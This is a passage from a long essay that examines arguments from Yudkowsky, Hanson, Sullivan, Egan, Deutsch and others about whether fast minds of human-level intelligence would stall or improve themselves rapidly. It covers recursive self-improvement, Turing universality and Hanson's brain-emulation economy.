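Yudkowsky did expect AI to stall at the level of architecture, but before it reached human intelligence. A program that doesn't understand how programs are put together can only speed up the parts it already has. His precedent was the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, whose rules of thumb could improve each other and themselves. Yudkowsky said its great weakness was that it couldn't program itself for new subjects.

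Once an AI understood its own architecture, it could write new abilities for itself, and he thought it would then reach superintelligence. An AI with every human ability would also keep the strengths of an ordinary computer, so it would already be well past us. His example combined Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves, and then have the answer. The AI could also have a special faculty for code, much as our brains have a part that handles vision. He compared programming without that faculty, as people do, to learning geometry without being able to picture a shape.

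In *Human AI to superhuman*, the essay extracts he posted to the mailing list, he summed up his forecast as a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The snap would start below human level, pass it rapidly and end somewhere far above it, where the AI could build new technology very fast. If so, no AI would spend long at the human level.

Yudkowsky's reasoning applies much less well to a sped-up human than to the machine he had in mind, which programmers build piece by piece and which can read its own code. He asked himself whether he could become superintelligent if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons. He answered that he didn't know, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first.

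### People as evidence for a natural limit

He then argued against his own position. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could be the point where every developing mind gets stuck. Anyone guessing where AIs will halt, he wrote, could do worse than to guess "the same place as all the other sentients". His own "Algernon's Law" also supported this guess. It holds that evolution would already have given us any simple, major improvement to intelligence that had no serious drawback.

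His reply was that brains do not redesign themselves. Genes set up a developmental process and supply the plans by which it wires the brain. A child's intelligence plays no part in the wiring. If there is a bottleneck, it is in that process, which is far less intelligent than a person and can't invent new architectures. The level it reached in humans therefore doesn't show how far a mind would get if it could rewrite itself.

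This answers the objection well, and the evidence for a natural limit was already weak. "All the other sentients" are humans, a single species with nearly identical genes, so their intelligence would cluster whether or not a limit existed.

Yudkowsky also claimed that human intelligence is easy to raise by giving more neurons to a particular ability. He expected the extra neurons to widen mental searches, reduce effort and, above all, make perception finer-grained. He compared a mind that knows a hundred words and understands the idea of a letter with six billion people who know a trillion words but don't understand that idea. If he was right, a gigantic mind would be unlikely to stay at human intelligence, because size alone would improve it. But he offered almost no support. He said that he had witnessed evidence and that the claim would be hard to prove without further experiments. He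 thought evolution had not taken this route because the extra neurons would need too much energy.

### What would end a ten-year stall

Yudkowsky wrote twice in the essay that More "could be right", and he described how a stall of up to ten years might happen. In his scenario, human programmers write much better code than the process that wires the brain, so an AI reaches human ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. The AI has no more computing power available, and it can't make its code more efficient than its creators did. Its intelligence might then stay at the human level while computers double in power two or three times.

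In the exchange with Hanson, he assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months. At that rate, three doublings take four and a half years, and power grows about a hundredfold in ten years. Better hardware therefore frees this AI.

Mildly transhuman minds already have far more hardware than they need for human thought. If a hundred times more computing power were enough to take them beyond human intelligence, they would already be there. So the ten-year limit doesn't apply to them, and Yudkowsky gave no other limit.

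### Big wins or many small insights

The snap depends on the idea that a few large discoveries account for most progress in intelligence, so an AI that makes the right one leaps ahead. Yudkowsky had said that the history of AI consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His examples were EURISKO, neural networks, a speech-recognition system, a theory of vision and a program that finds analogies.

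Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied on 10 September that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, someone should be able to write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that most of the skill must consist of many little insights that take years to learn. Hanson added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from EURISKO. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by collecting a huge number of small facts.

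Yudkowsky answered the same day by writing the page. He summarized each of his big wins in a sentence or two. He did the same for general relativity, saying that gravity is a curvature of space-time and that a falling object follows a straight line through it. He said that understanding those sentences takes years, but that this doesn't make the insight small. He also said that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

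Yudkowsky conceded more in this answer than he seems to have intended. He explained that general relativity is hard to understand because it is an insight into the complex structure of science, and that many small insights make up most of that structure. This is close to what Hanson was saying. But Yudkowsky chose at least one of his examples well, since neural networks later came to dominate AI and Cyc did not.

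They also disagreed about history. Hanson argued that human culture improves itself, since adults can change what they teach the young, and that it has done so in many small steps. Past breakthroughs raised the rate of growth without causing sudden jumps in level. The number of early modern humans, for example, did not increase a hundredfold within a few years. Yudkowsky replied that these were the wrong quantities to compare. Evolution made people smarter, and smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but their intelligence did not feed back into evolution or into itself, whereas a self-improving AI would use its intelligence to become more intelligent.

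Another member of the list, John Clark (1998), asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would first need to hear why the rate should rise. With mildly transhuman minds, the reason would be their speed. If people find a thousand insights a year, finding a billion takes a million years. An equally large and clever community running at 1,000 times human speed would need a thousand calendar years, and at a million times human speed it would need one, as long as nobody had to wait for experiments. The need for many small insights would therefore not, by itself, stop minds from becoming cleverer, but it would make the process gradual.

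Hanson made his stronger objection later in the month, in a thread called "AI big wins". He argued that an AI would sensibly try its easiest and most promising ideas first. As it improved, it would work through ideas faster, but the remaining ideas would be harder and more of them would fail. He asked why its abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems.

Suppose, as Hanson did for the sake of argument, that each successful idea makes the AI 10% better. If each improvement takes 10% less time than the one before, the result is Yudkowsky's snap, because any number of improvements together take no more than ten times as long as the first. But if each takes twice as long as the one before, even after accounting for the AI's growing ability, a thousandfold speedup brings only about ten more improvements in the same calendar time. Ten improvements of 10% make the AI about 2.6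 times better. A millionfold speedup brings about twenty, which make it 6.7 times better.

In the second case, a mind could be a million times faster than a human without being vastly cleverer, although its improvement would never stop completely. Yudkowsky had claimed in the October message that the curve of improvement is "either flat or sharp" for any reasonable relation between ability and progress. The relation in this example is reasonable, but the curve is neither flat nor sharp.

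Yudkowsky said this was the kind of objection he had wanted to hear, and agreed that ideas run out at any fixed level of intelligence. But he thought it mattered more whether the AI reached the next level before its ideas ran out. He compared its progress to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. The climber either reaches the top or gets stuck below a rung it can't reach until a human gives it a boost. If it fails on the fourth try, it will almost certainly fail on the sixteenth. He expected any given model of AI either to use up its potential within hours or to get stuck on work that would take centuries.

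He attributed the steadiness of human progress to the variety of people. Most researchers are competent and a few are creative, and no bottleneck lasts forever because a genius eventually turns up. An AI is more like a single person. If all the world's physicists were linked and equally able, they would make no progress on gravity until they all had Newton's ability, and then no more until they all had Einstein's.

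By this reasoning, mildly transhuman minds are most likely to remain stuck if there is only one of them or if they are all identical copies. A large and varied population of fast minds would have its own geniuses. If a genius appears, say, once a century at human speed, one would appear about every five weeks at a speedup of 1,000. They might still be geniuses of the ordinary human kind, but human geniuses have ended every scientific bottleneck so far.

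Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. They took up the same dispute in a much longer debate in 2008, to which Hanson contributed the essay *I Heart Cyc*.

### Yudkowsky's later view of his early work

Yudkowsky was less certain in 1998 than his language about blasphemy suggests. In his answer to Hanson on 10 September, he listed his predictions and divided the list with a line marked "Begin guesses". Above the line he put the claims that an AI would reach human intelligence once it had mastered architecture, and that human intelligence is easy to enhance. Below the line he put the sudden snap that would carry the AI far beyond us. He added that his own projections probably rested on flawed assumptions, since everyone else's did.

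He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes all of *Singularity Analysis*, though he did not abandon every idea in it. In the essay he confidently predicted that a superintelligence would discard arbitrary goals in favour of rational ones, and he came to regard this way of thinking about goals as a serious mistake. But he never accepted that minds naturally stop at the human level, and in 2013 he was still arguing that self-improvement could take machines far beyond it.

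He did find a failure of imagination in his own early work. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that as late as 2002 he was attached to "humanish mind designs", which he imagined improving but always took as his starting point. He admitted with some embarrassment that trying to write a science-fiction story about a process that steers events towards a result without being a mind finally ended this attachment.

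## Minds that can already understand everything

One argument for a limit to minds, which doesn't depend on engineering, holds that people crossed a threshold when they became able to reason abstractly, and that there is no second threshold above it. On this view, minds past the threshold differ in speed and memory but can all understand the same things. If this is right, a fast mind of human intelligence could not become a cleverer kind of mind, because no such kind is possible.

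### Sullivan, Egan and Deutsch

In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan, a member of the Extropians list, replied to Yudkowsky, who thought that superhuman "Powers" might work out why anything exists. Sullivan saw no evidence for thoughts that people are intrinsically unable to think. He pictured all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A newborn Power might find the whole tree obvious and explore new branches faster than we can, but it would still be inside the same square, and a broad-minded person with enough time could probably follow it.

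He compared such a Power to a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and a person to one with 4 kilobytes. Both are computers, though the first has about four thousand times as much memory. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he wrote that the existence of such a difference between us and any higher mind was "purely a matter of belief". His thesis, which he called very vague, was that "all undamaged human beings, and other sentiences, share the same area of comprehensibility". He added that he might never know if he was wrong.

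Hanson made a similar argument in the same debate. He said goldfish fail to understand us because they can't understand anything abstractly, whereas even a very stupid computer program can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail.

The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan, who has a mathematics degree and has worked as a programmer, reached the same view by way of computing. In Blackford's *Aurealis interview* (2009), he said there was a limit to how far science could keep humbling humans, as it has since Copernicus, because anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning is in one sense the equal of anyone else who has. Aliens with a billion years of history would know a great deal that we don't, but he believed that with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us. On this account, advanced ideas are hard mostly because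 they are unfamiliar. He remarked that many card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics of curved space.

The third version comes from David Deutsch, the physicist who conceived the universal quantum computer (Barnum 2012). In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the central passages. In one, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

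Deutsch replies that if Rees means our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack some other quality that no machine could supply, he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". In a later chapter, Deutsch guesses that every true AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer like us.

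### What Turing universality means

All three draw on a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Each Turing machine follows its own fixed list of rules, and Turing proved that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other. Somebody must first write a description of the other machine on the universal machine's tape. The universal machine then looks up what the other machine would do next, does it, and repeats this until the calculation ends.

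Any ordinary computer is universal in this way, apart from its limited memory. Once a machine has crossed that line, better hardware makes it faster and lets it handle larger problems, but adds no new kind of calculation. Egan's example was his Amiga 500, a home computer from 1988. He could program it to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. (He would need a lot of patience. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so two gigabytes of memory would fill well over 2,000 of them.)

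A person with pencil and paper can follow the same kind of rules and is therefore universal until the paper runs out. One participant in the Deutsch discussion objects that a universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, while nobody can wipe and reload a brain. Some built-in structure, such as the innate grammar proposed by the linguist Noam Chomsky, might constrain human thought forever. Another participant answers that people can make more memory as they need it. This addresses the memory limit but doesn't show that the brain's own ways of thinking are unlimited.

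### From simulating to understanding

The argument from Turing's theorem to universal understanding goes roughly as follows. A superintelligence is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. A person with enough paper and time could do the same simulation by hand. The simulation would contain everything the superintelligence understands, so the person could understand all of it too.

The last step doesn't follow. Bostrom's twenty poodles could run the same simulation, and nobody thinks they would understand quantum theory afterwards. If carrying out a computation were enough for understanding, the threshold would lie far below abstract reasoning, and humans would not be special for having crossed it. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a blog post in which Blackford shared the passage about the notebook, objects that the argument would imply that earthworms can understand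 us, because they have neurons too. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram finds something like intelligence throughout nature if the word means only computation, but he does not count most of those systems as intelligent in the way humans are.

A person can also understand a result without computing it. A participant in the Deutsch discussion uses the example of the Ackermann function, which produces enormous numbers from small ones. He says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Although the number has too many digits to fit in the universe, a mathematician can prove in a few lines that it is three less than a power of two, and therefore odd.

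Yudkowsky made the main objection in 1998, in a part of *Singularity Analysis* addressed to Sullivan. He called the mathematical version of the thesis "flat wrong". His counterexample was a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion states can produce. (A state is roughly one entry in the machine's list of rules.) A person with unlimited time and paper could work through the process step by step. But Yudkowsky put the number of connections in a human brain at a hundred trillion, a ten-thousandth of a quintillion. The brain could represent small parts of the process but never its overall behaviour, so it could not notice that behaviour, let alone understand it.

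Yudkowsky's objection proves less than he claimed. Sullivan had already allowed that there could be "ideas we don't have the memory to hold the parts of", and he counted this as a difference in size. It is also unclear what smaller minds would be missing. If no smaller machine can produce the output, then the output has no short description, and much of it may be like a telephone directory, too long to memorise but with nothing deep in it. Even a mind large enough to hold all of it might have nothing interesting to say about it. Yudkowsky himself doubted that real superintelligences would work with information on that scale.

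He had a better argument, which doesn't depend on size. A sufficiently clever mind might write a short program that people could read in full but not understand, because the way it works is too complicated. An abstract model with only a few dozen parts could be too hard for us to understand if every part affected the others in several ways at once. Studying the parts one at a time wouldn't help, because the explanation lies in how they combine. He added that if he simulated all of a reader's neurons by hand, he would probably never find out what the reader was thinking.

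Egan's version holds up better against this than the simple argument does. He said only that he suspected "something broadly similar" to Turing's result applies to minds, with the same general-purpose tools underlying all abstract thought. This is a conjecture about understanding that uses Turing's theorem as an analogy. The theorem doesn't support it, and Egan offered no separate evidence. His fiction isn't evidence either. The characters in his novel *Incandescence* can take whole bodies of knowledge from a library at will, but they think from moment to moment as people do now. He told Blackford that future minds might be much harder to relate to, but that there was little point in writing a novel about them.

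### Deutsch's dilemma

Deutsch's argument rests on the claim that the world is explicable, and he does not need to treat simulating as understanding. One of his defenders in the online discussion notes that he allows that there may be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which would be unnecessary if computing were enough for understanding.

But a world can have explanations that some of its inhabitants can't understand. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, though it explains the world they live in, and nothing about that is supernatural. If a cleverer species stood to us as we stand to chimpanzees, the world would still have explanations, but we couldn't follow some of them. Deutsch therefore needs a reason to believe that the gap between chimpanzees and people is the last one. He says that the abilities that make someone a person all seem to have arrived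 in a single jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument for placing them at different levels, so he "tentatively" assumes that they belong together. He is open about this being an assumption, but it is the most important part of his theory.

This assumption is also difficult to test. As one critic in the discussion says, a human can't think of something that no human can think of, and at most we can notice that we are confused. Sullivan worries that he might never find out, and that worry applies to Deutsch as well.

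Another reader of Blackford's post brings up a different defence, from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson argued against the idea that two groups of thinkers could have conceptual schemes so different that neither could translate the other. If he was right, someone could translate whatever aliens think, given enough time. But a reader may still be unable to understand a good translation. A participant in the Deutsch discussion says that he couldn't have explained to himself in kindergarten what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors. He could have learned each manipulation of symbols, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a step he had forgotten. By early high school he could probably have followed the explanation. Both sides can use this example, because the child did come to understand, but only after his brain had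 grown as well as his knowledge.

The *Scientific American* blog post *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* is blunter and calls Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional thinking". Its criticism is mainly about the prospects of science. Even if Deutsch were right about minds, science could stall, for example because the next experiment needed an accelerator the size of a planet.

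### Paper, tools and abstraction

The best defence of universality starts from the fact that people write things down when a problem is too big for them. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Sullivan explained how this works in a September 1998 post to the debate among Finney and colleagues. An unaided brain has to invent ideas, evaluate them and remember them. People can leave much of the remembering to paper, which frees more of the brain for invention and criticism. They can then leave much of the evaluating to computers, which do it with superhuman speed and accuracy.

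Harald Striepe, a reader of Blackford's post, points out that understanding a complex relationship requires a mind to model several things at once. A notebook doesn't increase the number of things its owner can consider at once. Deutsch's dilemma omits this limit, because he considers speed and total memory and then jumps to powers that no machine could supply. The amount a mind can consider at once is an ordinary physical quantity, but neither more speed nor more total memory increases it.

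Abstraction partly makes up for how few things people can keep in mind at once. People cannot picture a million objects, but they can write "a million" and calculate with it. An engineer who has understood an amplifier can draw it as a single box in a larger circuit, and later draw that circuit as a box too. She needs to keep only a few things in mind at each level, so the number she can handle at once doesn't limit how complicated the finished machine can be. Abstraction has extended human understanding more than anything else we know of, and it has worked for thousands of years without any change to the brain.

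Dividing a subject into boxes works only if people can ignore what is inside each box. Yudkowsky's few dozen parts, each affecting all the others, can't be divided this way. The dispute is therefore about whether everything that has an explanation has one that people can divide into pieces small enough to understand. The history of science supports Deutsch and Egan, but the record is biased because it includes only the explanations that people managed to find.

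The four-colour theorem is a borderline case. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Mathematicians can follow the strategy and verify the program, but nobody keeps all the cases in mind, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't learn from the proof why four colours are enough. Deutsch could say that we have understood the proof with a computer's help, while his critics could say that we know the theorem is true but don't understand it.

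One critic in the online discussion accepts that tools help, but thinks that if Einstein needed the pencil, the understanding belonged to Einstein and the pencil together. The critic grants that Einstein could memorize the important results and reason further with them. But in the critic's view, someone who built a computer the size of a solar system and watched it simulate a person wouldn't understand that person in the usual sense. The critic thinks someone who slowly added hardware to his own brain might come to understand anything, because the additions could become part of his mind, although he couldn't explain what he learned to his earlier self.

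Sullivan accepted that understanding could be spread across many people. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he concluded that companies were already superintelligences of a kind. Hanson likewise argued that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but that humanity as a whole does not. This changes the position from the claim that each person can understand everything to the claim that a large enough organisation of people can, which is easier to defend. That might be enough for mildly transhuman minds, since they could form organisations as large as their computers allowed.

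### The price of a slower method

Even if people can eventually understand anything, they may not have enough time. A reader who signs as D replies to Egan that his own ability to understand all the thoughts of the physicist Edward Witten, given arbitrary amounts of time, doesn't do him much good when his time is limited. Fast minds would have less of this problem, since a millionfold speedup would give them 100 million years of thought per century, but even that can be far too little.

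Some methods take exponentially more steps than others as a problem grows. For example, a lock might open for only one setting of *n* switches. A cleverer mind sees a pattern and finds the setting in *n*² steps, while a less clever one has to try every combination, which can take 2ⁿ steps. The cleverer mind runs at human speed, taking one step per second, and the less clever one runs a million times faster.

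| Number of switches | Cleverer mind at human speed | Less clever mind, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 minutes | 1 second |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 27 minutes | 13 days |
| 60 | 1 hour | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 40 million billion years |

With 20 switches, the fast mind wins easily. With 60, it loses by tens of thousands of calendar years, each of which it experiences as a million years. Given unlimited time, both minds can open every lock, so by that test they differ only in speed. But for anyone who has to deal with them, the fast mind would not be a superintelligence and the other would. The test is too generous when it allows more time than the universe has existed.

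A defender of Deutsch could reply that a better method is a piece of knowledge. If the cleverer mind can explain the pattern, the fast mind can learn it and open the 100-switch lock in a hundredth of a second. If nobody explains it, the fast mind can look for the pattern instead of trying combinations. This is a good reply when people could find the method or follow an explanation of it. It fails if the cleverer mind relies on a skill that it can't put into words, as people do when they recognise a face.

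Cleverness also wouldn't help with some problems. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in the 1998 debate, pointed to one called "Succinct Circuit Value". Computer scientists have proved that an ordinary computer can't solve it efficiently. Nielsen said that the proof covered quantum computers too, but whether they could solve it efficiently is still an open question. On ordinary hardware, a superintelligence would face the same rapid growth in the number of steps as everyone else, and could gain only by running faster or using more machines. Fast minds of ordinary intelligence would be at little disadvantage if most of the important problems were like this, but nobody has shown that they are.

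So a claim about what minds can eventually understand isn't enough to show that fast minds of ordinary human intelligence would be the final stage. That conclusion also requires that no mind can be vastly more efficient than ours at finding things out, and none of the three writers argues for that directly.

### If the claim is true

If both conditions held, the stage would be permanent in both calendar time and subjective time. Yudkowsky's "Basic upper limit" would have a real cause, and no amount of research could produce a mind that understood things people never could. Minds might keep getting faster and larger, as Hutter's speed explosion allows, but none would become what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence.

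Even people who could understand each discovery made by fast minds couldn't keep up with all of them. Sullivan accepted that beings "thinking a thousand times faster than we do" might arise and "swamp us all", although he thought this neither inevitable nor very likely. Suppose that studying a discovery takes a hundredth of the time a person would need to make it. A person who did nothing but study could then keep up with one mind running at 100 times human speed. At 1,000 times, the person would need ten years to study each calendar year of that mind's work, and at a million times, 10,000 years. No one could keep up with a whole population of such minds, even for the first week.

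Sullivan thought such bewilderment was largely a matter of perspective, because progress baffles people who have not kept up with it, such as isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society. He expected people who contributed to the changes to be able to follow them, and thought everyone else could too, perhaps with much better education. He also saw no reason for progress to become explosive. He wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that the result was exponential growth.

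Egan likewise doubted that an AI would rewrite itself into something effectively omnipotent. He conceded that this doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic, but said that people who consider it overwhelmingly likely are "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". His belief in universality doesn't settle that dispute, because even if every mind can understand the same things, an AI could still improve its speed and methods until it controlled most of what happens.

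If human minds are universal, people left behind by faster minds would lack only speed. Although Vinge's dog would gain nothing from thinking faster, these people could catch up by moving to the same hardware as the faster minds.

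## A civilisation of sped-up brain emulations

The most detailed description of fast minds with ordinary human intelligence is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about human minds moved onto faster hardware. It expands *If Uploads Come First*, his 1994 essay in the transhumanist magazine Extropy. Hanson's emulations, which he calls "ems", are about as clever as the people they copy. Nearly everything strange about their world arises because computers can run them fast and anyone with spare hardware can duplicate them.

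### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson expects these minds to stay human because copying a brain takes far less knowledge than designing one. Researchers would need models that predict how each of the brain's small parts, such as cells and the synapses that connect them, responds to its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run all the models together on a computer. If the models are good enough, the computer will act as the person would have acted. Nobody has to know how the parts combine to produce reasoning or memory.

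He compares this to porting software to a different type of computer. A programmer who understands the programming language can port a program without understanding how it works. She can then run it on a faster machine and make a million copies, but she can't do much to improve it. For the same reason, Hanson assumes in the book that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Slate Star Codex (*Book Review*, 2016). He expected many of these tweaks to resemble psychiatric drugs, except that an engineer could apply them to a single region of the brain.

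Choosing which people to copy would probably raise the emulations' ability more than tweaking them would. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. The average emulation would therefore be far abler than the average person, but none would be much abler than the ablest person scanned. Hanson also noted in 1994 that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative work. Yudkowsky credited the variety of people with getting human science past its bottlenecks, and a population copied from a few hundred brains would have little of that variety.

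In the 1994 essay, Hanson named two developments that would end the era. Somebody might build human-level AI that runs on equally cheap hardware, or researchers might learn enough about the brain's overall organisation to change minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts. His era is therefore a version of Yudkowsky's bottleneck with a specific cause, ignorance of how brains work, and it lasts until the emulations overcome that ignorance or find a way around it.

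### Two years or two thousand

Hanson puts the typical speed at 1,000 times human speed and guesses that the era may last only "a year or two", after which something else will happen, though he doesn't know what. At that speed, an emulation would experience 2,000 years in two calendar years, about as long as the time since the early Roman Empire.

Other emulations would run much faster or slower, because speed costs money. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that running an emulation at a million times human speed would cost at least a million times as much as running one at human speed. Retired emulations would slow down to save money. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives his middle estimate for the slowest ones as one ten-billionth of human speed.

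| Speed compared with a human | How long a two-year era feels |
|---|---|
| One ten-billionth (middle estimate for the slowest) | 6 thousandths of a second |
| One millionth | 1 minute |
| Human speed | 2 years |
| 1,000 times (typical) | 2,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 million years |

No single mind would work through those 2,000 years. Hanson estimates that an emulation could work usefully for perhaps a subjective century before it had to retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, that century would take about five weeks. Most copies would exist for only a few hours before they ended or retired. In 1994 he suggested that a mind with hundreds or thousands of years of experience might go mad or become less able to learn. If he is right about the century, neither a fast mind nor a human could finish alone a problem that takes 300 years of continuous thought. The civilisation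 could spend 2,000 years on the problem, but each generation would have to hand the work on to the next, as people do now.

The era is short in calendar time because its economy grows so fast. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Once employers can copy workers, the supply of labour can grow as fast as factories can build computers. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines similar in quantity and value to their own. On his blog, he uses a doubling time of one month. At that rate, the economy would double 24 times in two years, which would take about 360 years at today's rate.

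### An explosion that feels slow from inside

An economy that doubles every month would seem explosive to a human, but an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that month as 83 years. For the emulation, the economy would grow by less than 1% per subjective year, compared with nearly 5% a year for an economy that doubles every fifteen years. Alexander lists "little noticeable technological change" among the book's surprising predictions.

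Hanson also wrote in 1994 that computers would seem slower to fast minds, interest rates would seem lower, and the Earth would feel bigger. Fast minds that wanted bodies might choose tiny ones, since a body 260 times shorter than ours can move about 260 times as fast. He calculated that a person 7 millimetres tall, with a brain built from nanomechanical parts, could think and move at that speed on 16 watts. "Such uploads would glow like Tinkerbell in air", he wrote, though they could live under water to keep cool. An artificial sun could rise for them every five and a half minutes.

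The limiting case is Hutter's simulated world, where the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so nothing inside seems any faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that speeding up a simulated world has, at first glimpse, "no subjective effect".

The researchers in Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings would not experience an explosion either. Each doubling takes two years of their own time, so they would see what Hutter calls a speed explosion as steady progress in computers, much as people saw in the late twentieth century.

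Unlike Hutter's inhabitants, Hanson's emulations have some surroundings that don't speed up with them, such as factories and light signals. But they too could live through thousands of years of wars, fashions and discoveries while every mind remained about as clever as ours.

### What 2,000 years of research might find

The main objection to Hanson's scenario is that some of those discoveries would be about minds. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, and their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson described a race to build emulations in which no project gets much more than a year ahead and the economy settles into a new, faster rate of growth. He expected researchers to look for ways to reorganise and expand minds, but thought that they would make the easy gains first, as usual, and that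 the remaining problems would be "very hard to crack".

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, asked Hanson to imagine that he could study the relevant work for a hundred years in eight hours, a speedup of about 110,000 times, and then split into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. He asked whether Hanson really believed, from his experience of AI research, that he couldn't then build a superhuman AI within a month. In that month the copies would do more than 80 million years of work, and they could experiment on working brain emulations. Hanson replied only that he had assumed emulations without other forms of machine intelligence in his post, and that the alternatives needed separate posts.

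In a guest post the same day, Shulman described a feedback loop in which emulated researchers make emulations cheaper to run. He let *s* stand for the years of research already spent on the design of emulations, *h* for the amount of hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*

As *s* grows, *e* grows too, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who find ways to run emulations on even less hardware. Diminishing returns may offset each gain when the project has little hardware. But Shulman expected runaway feedback if a government gave the project a large share of its country's server farms.

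He called the result an intelligence explosion, but *e* measures the number of researchers, not their intelligence. As *e* rises, the project gets more emulations or faster ones, which by itself is closer to Hutter's speed explosion. Something cleverer appears only if the larger workforce designs a better mind. Shulman's question about the million copies is therefore the more serious challenge to Hanson.

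Yudkowsky agreed that emulations alone would not be an intelligence explosion. He called them "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and described Hanson's scenario as "just more of the same but faster". He also thought emulations would be difficult to modify without superhuman intelligence. But Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this undermined Hanson's scenario, because anyone who could make the software a thousand times more efficient without driving the emulation insane would understand it well enough to upgrade it.

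Hanson replied that he was measuring these savings against a first emulation that would probably be more detailed than necessary. This is reasonable. The first emulation might track millions of molecules that make no difference to thought, and engineers could discover this without knowing how thinking works, by leaving some out and checking whether the emulation still behaved normally. But they would also learn something from each test about which features of the brain matter, so a long programme of these tests would gradually reduce the ignorance that Hanson's era depends on.

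Alexander expected brain science to advance very quickly. The main obstacles today are that opening someone's brain may kill them and that governments object to such experiments. He thought that emulation would remove both. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any that died. Yudkowsky had feared in 1998 that if he could reprogram his own neurons he would cripple himself by accident, but a saved copy makes that kind of accident reversible. (Whether the experiments would be ethical is another matter. Yudkowsky compared discarding failed versions to murder, while Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with experiments on a willing volunteer.)

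Improving emulations would also be profitable. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry. One that did better work would presumably be worth even more.

Alexander also doubted that emulations would remain recognisably human. He feared that employers would give them simulated stimulants and take control of the brain's reward centres, until they thought only about work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and office politics help people build relationships. Hanson expected competitive emulations to keep most of the brain's existing machinery and adapt it to new purposes.

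Yudkowsky's mildly transhuman beings had both human smartness and human personality, but if Alexander is right, emulations could lose most of their personality early in the era without becoming any smarter.

### Ten doublings before something cleverer

Hanson later replied on Overcoming Bias to critics who thought that ordinary AI would follow emulations within hours. He estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. At today's rate, the economy doubles twenty times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway through and AI advances in step with the economy, AI would need ten more doublings, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. Hanson expects each doubling to fit a career of a century or more, so he counts the ten months as at least ten subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, they would be about 830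 subjective years.

He accepted that access to emulated brains would help AI researchers, but doubted that it would double their rate of progress. He compared a brain to someone else's tangled machine code, from which it is very hard to learn how to program. Even if the rate did double, five doublings and five subjective centuries would be left. He also thought the era might last longer because progress in computer hardware seemed to be slowing, and because much of the economy's growth might come from making more emulations, which wouldn't bring AI any closer.

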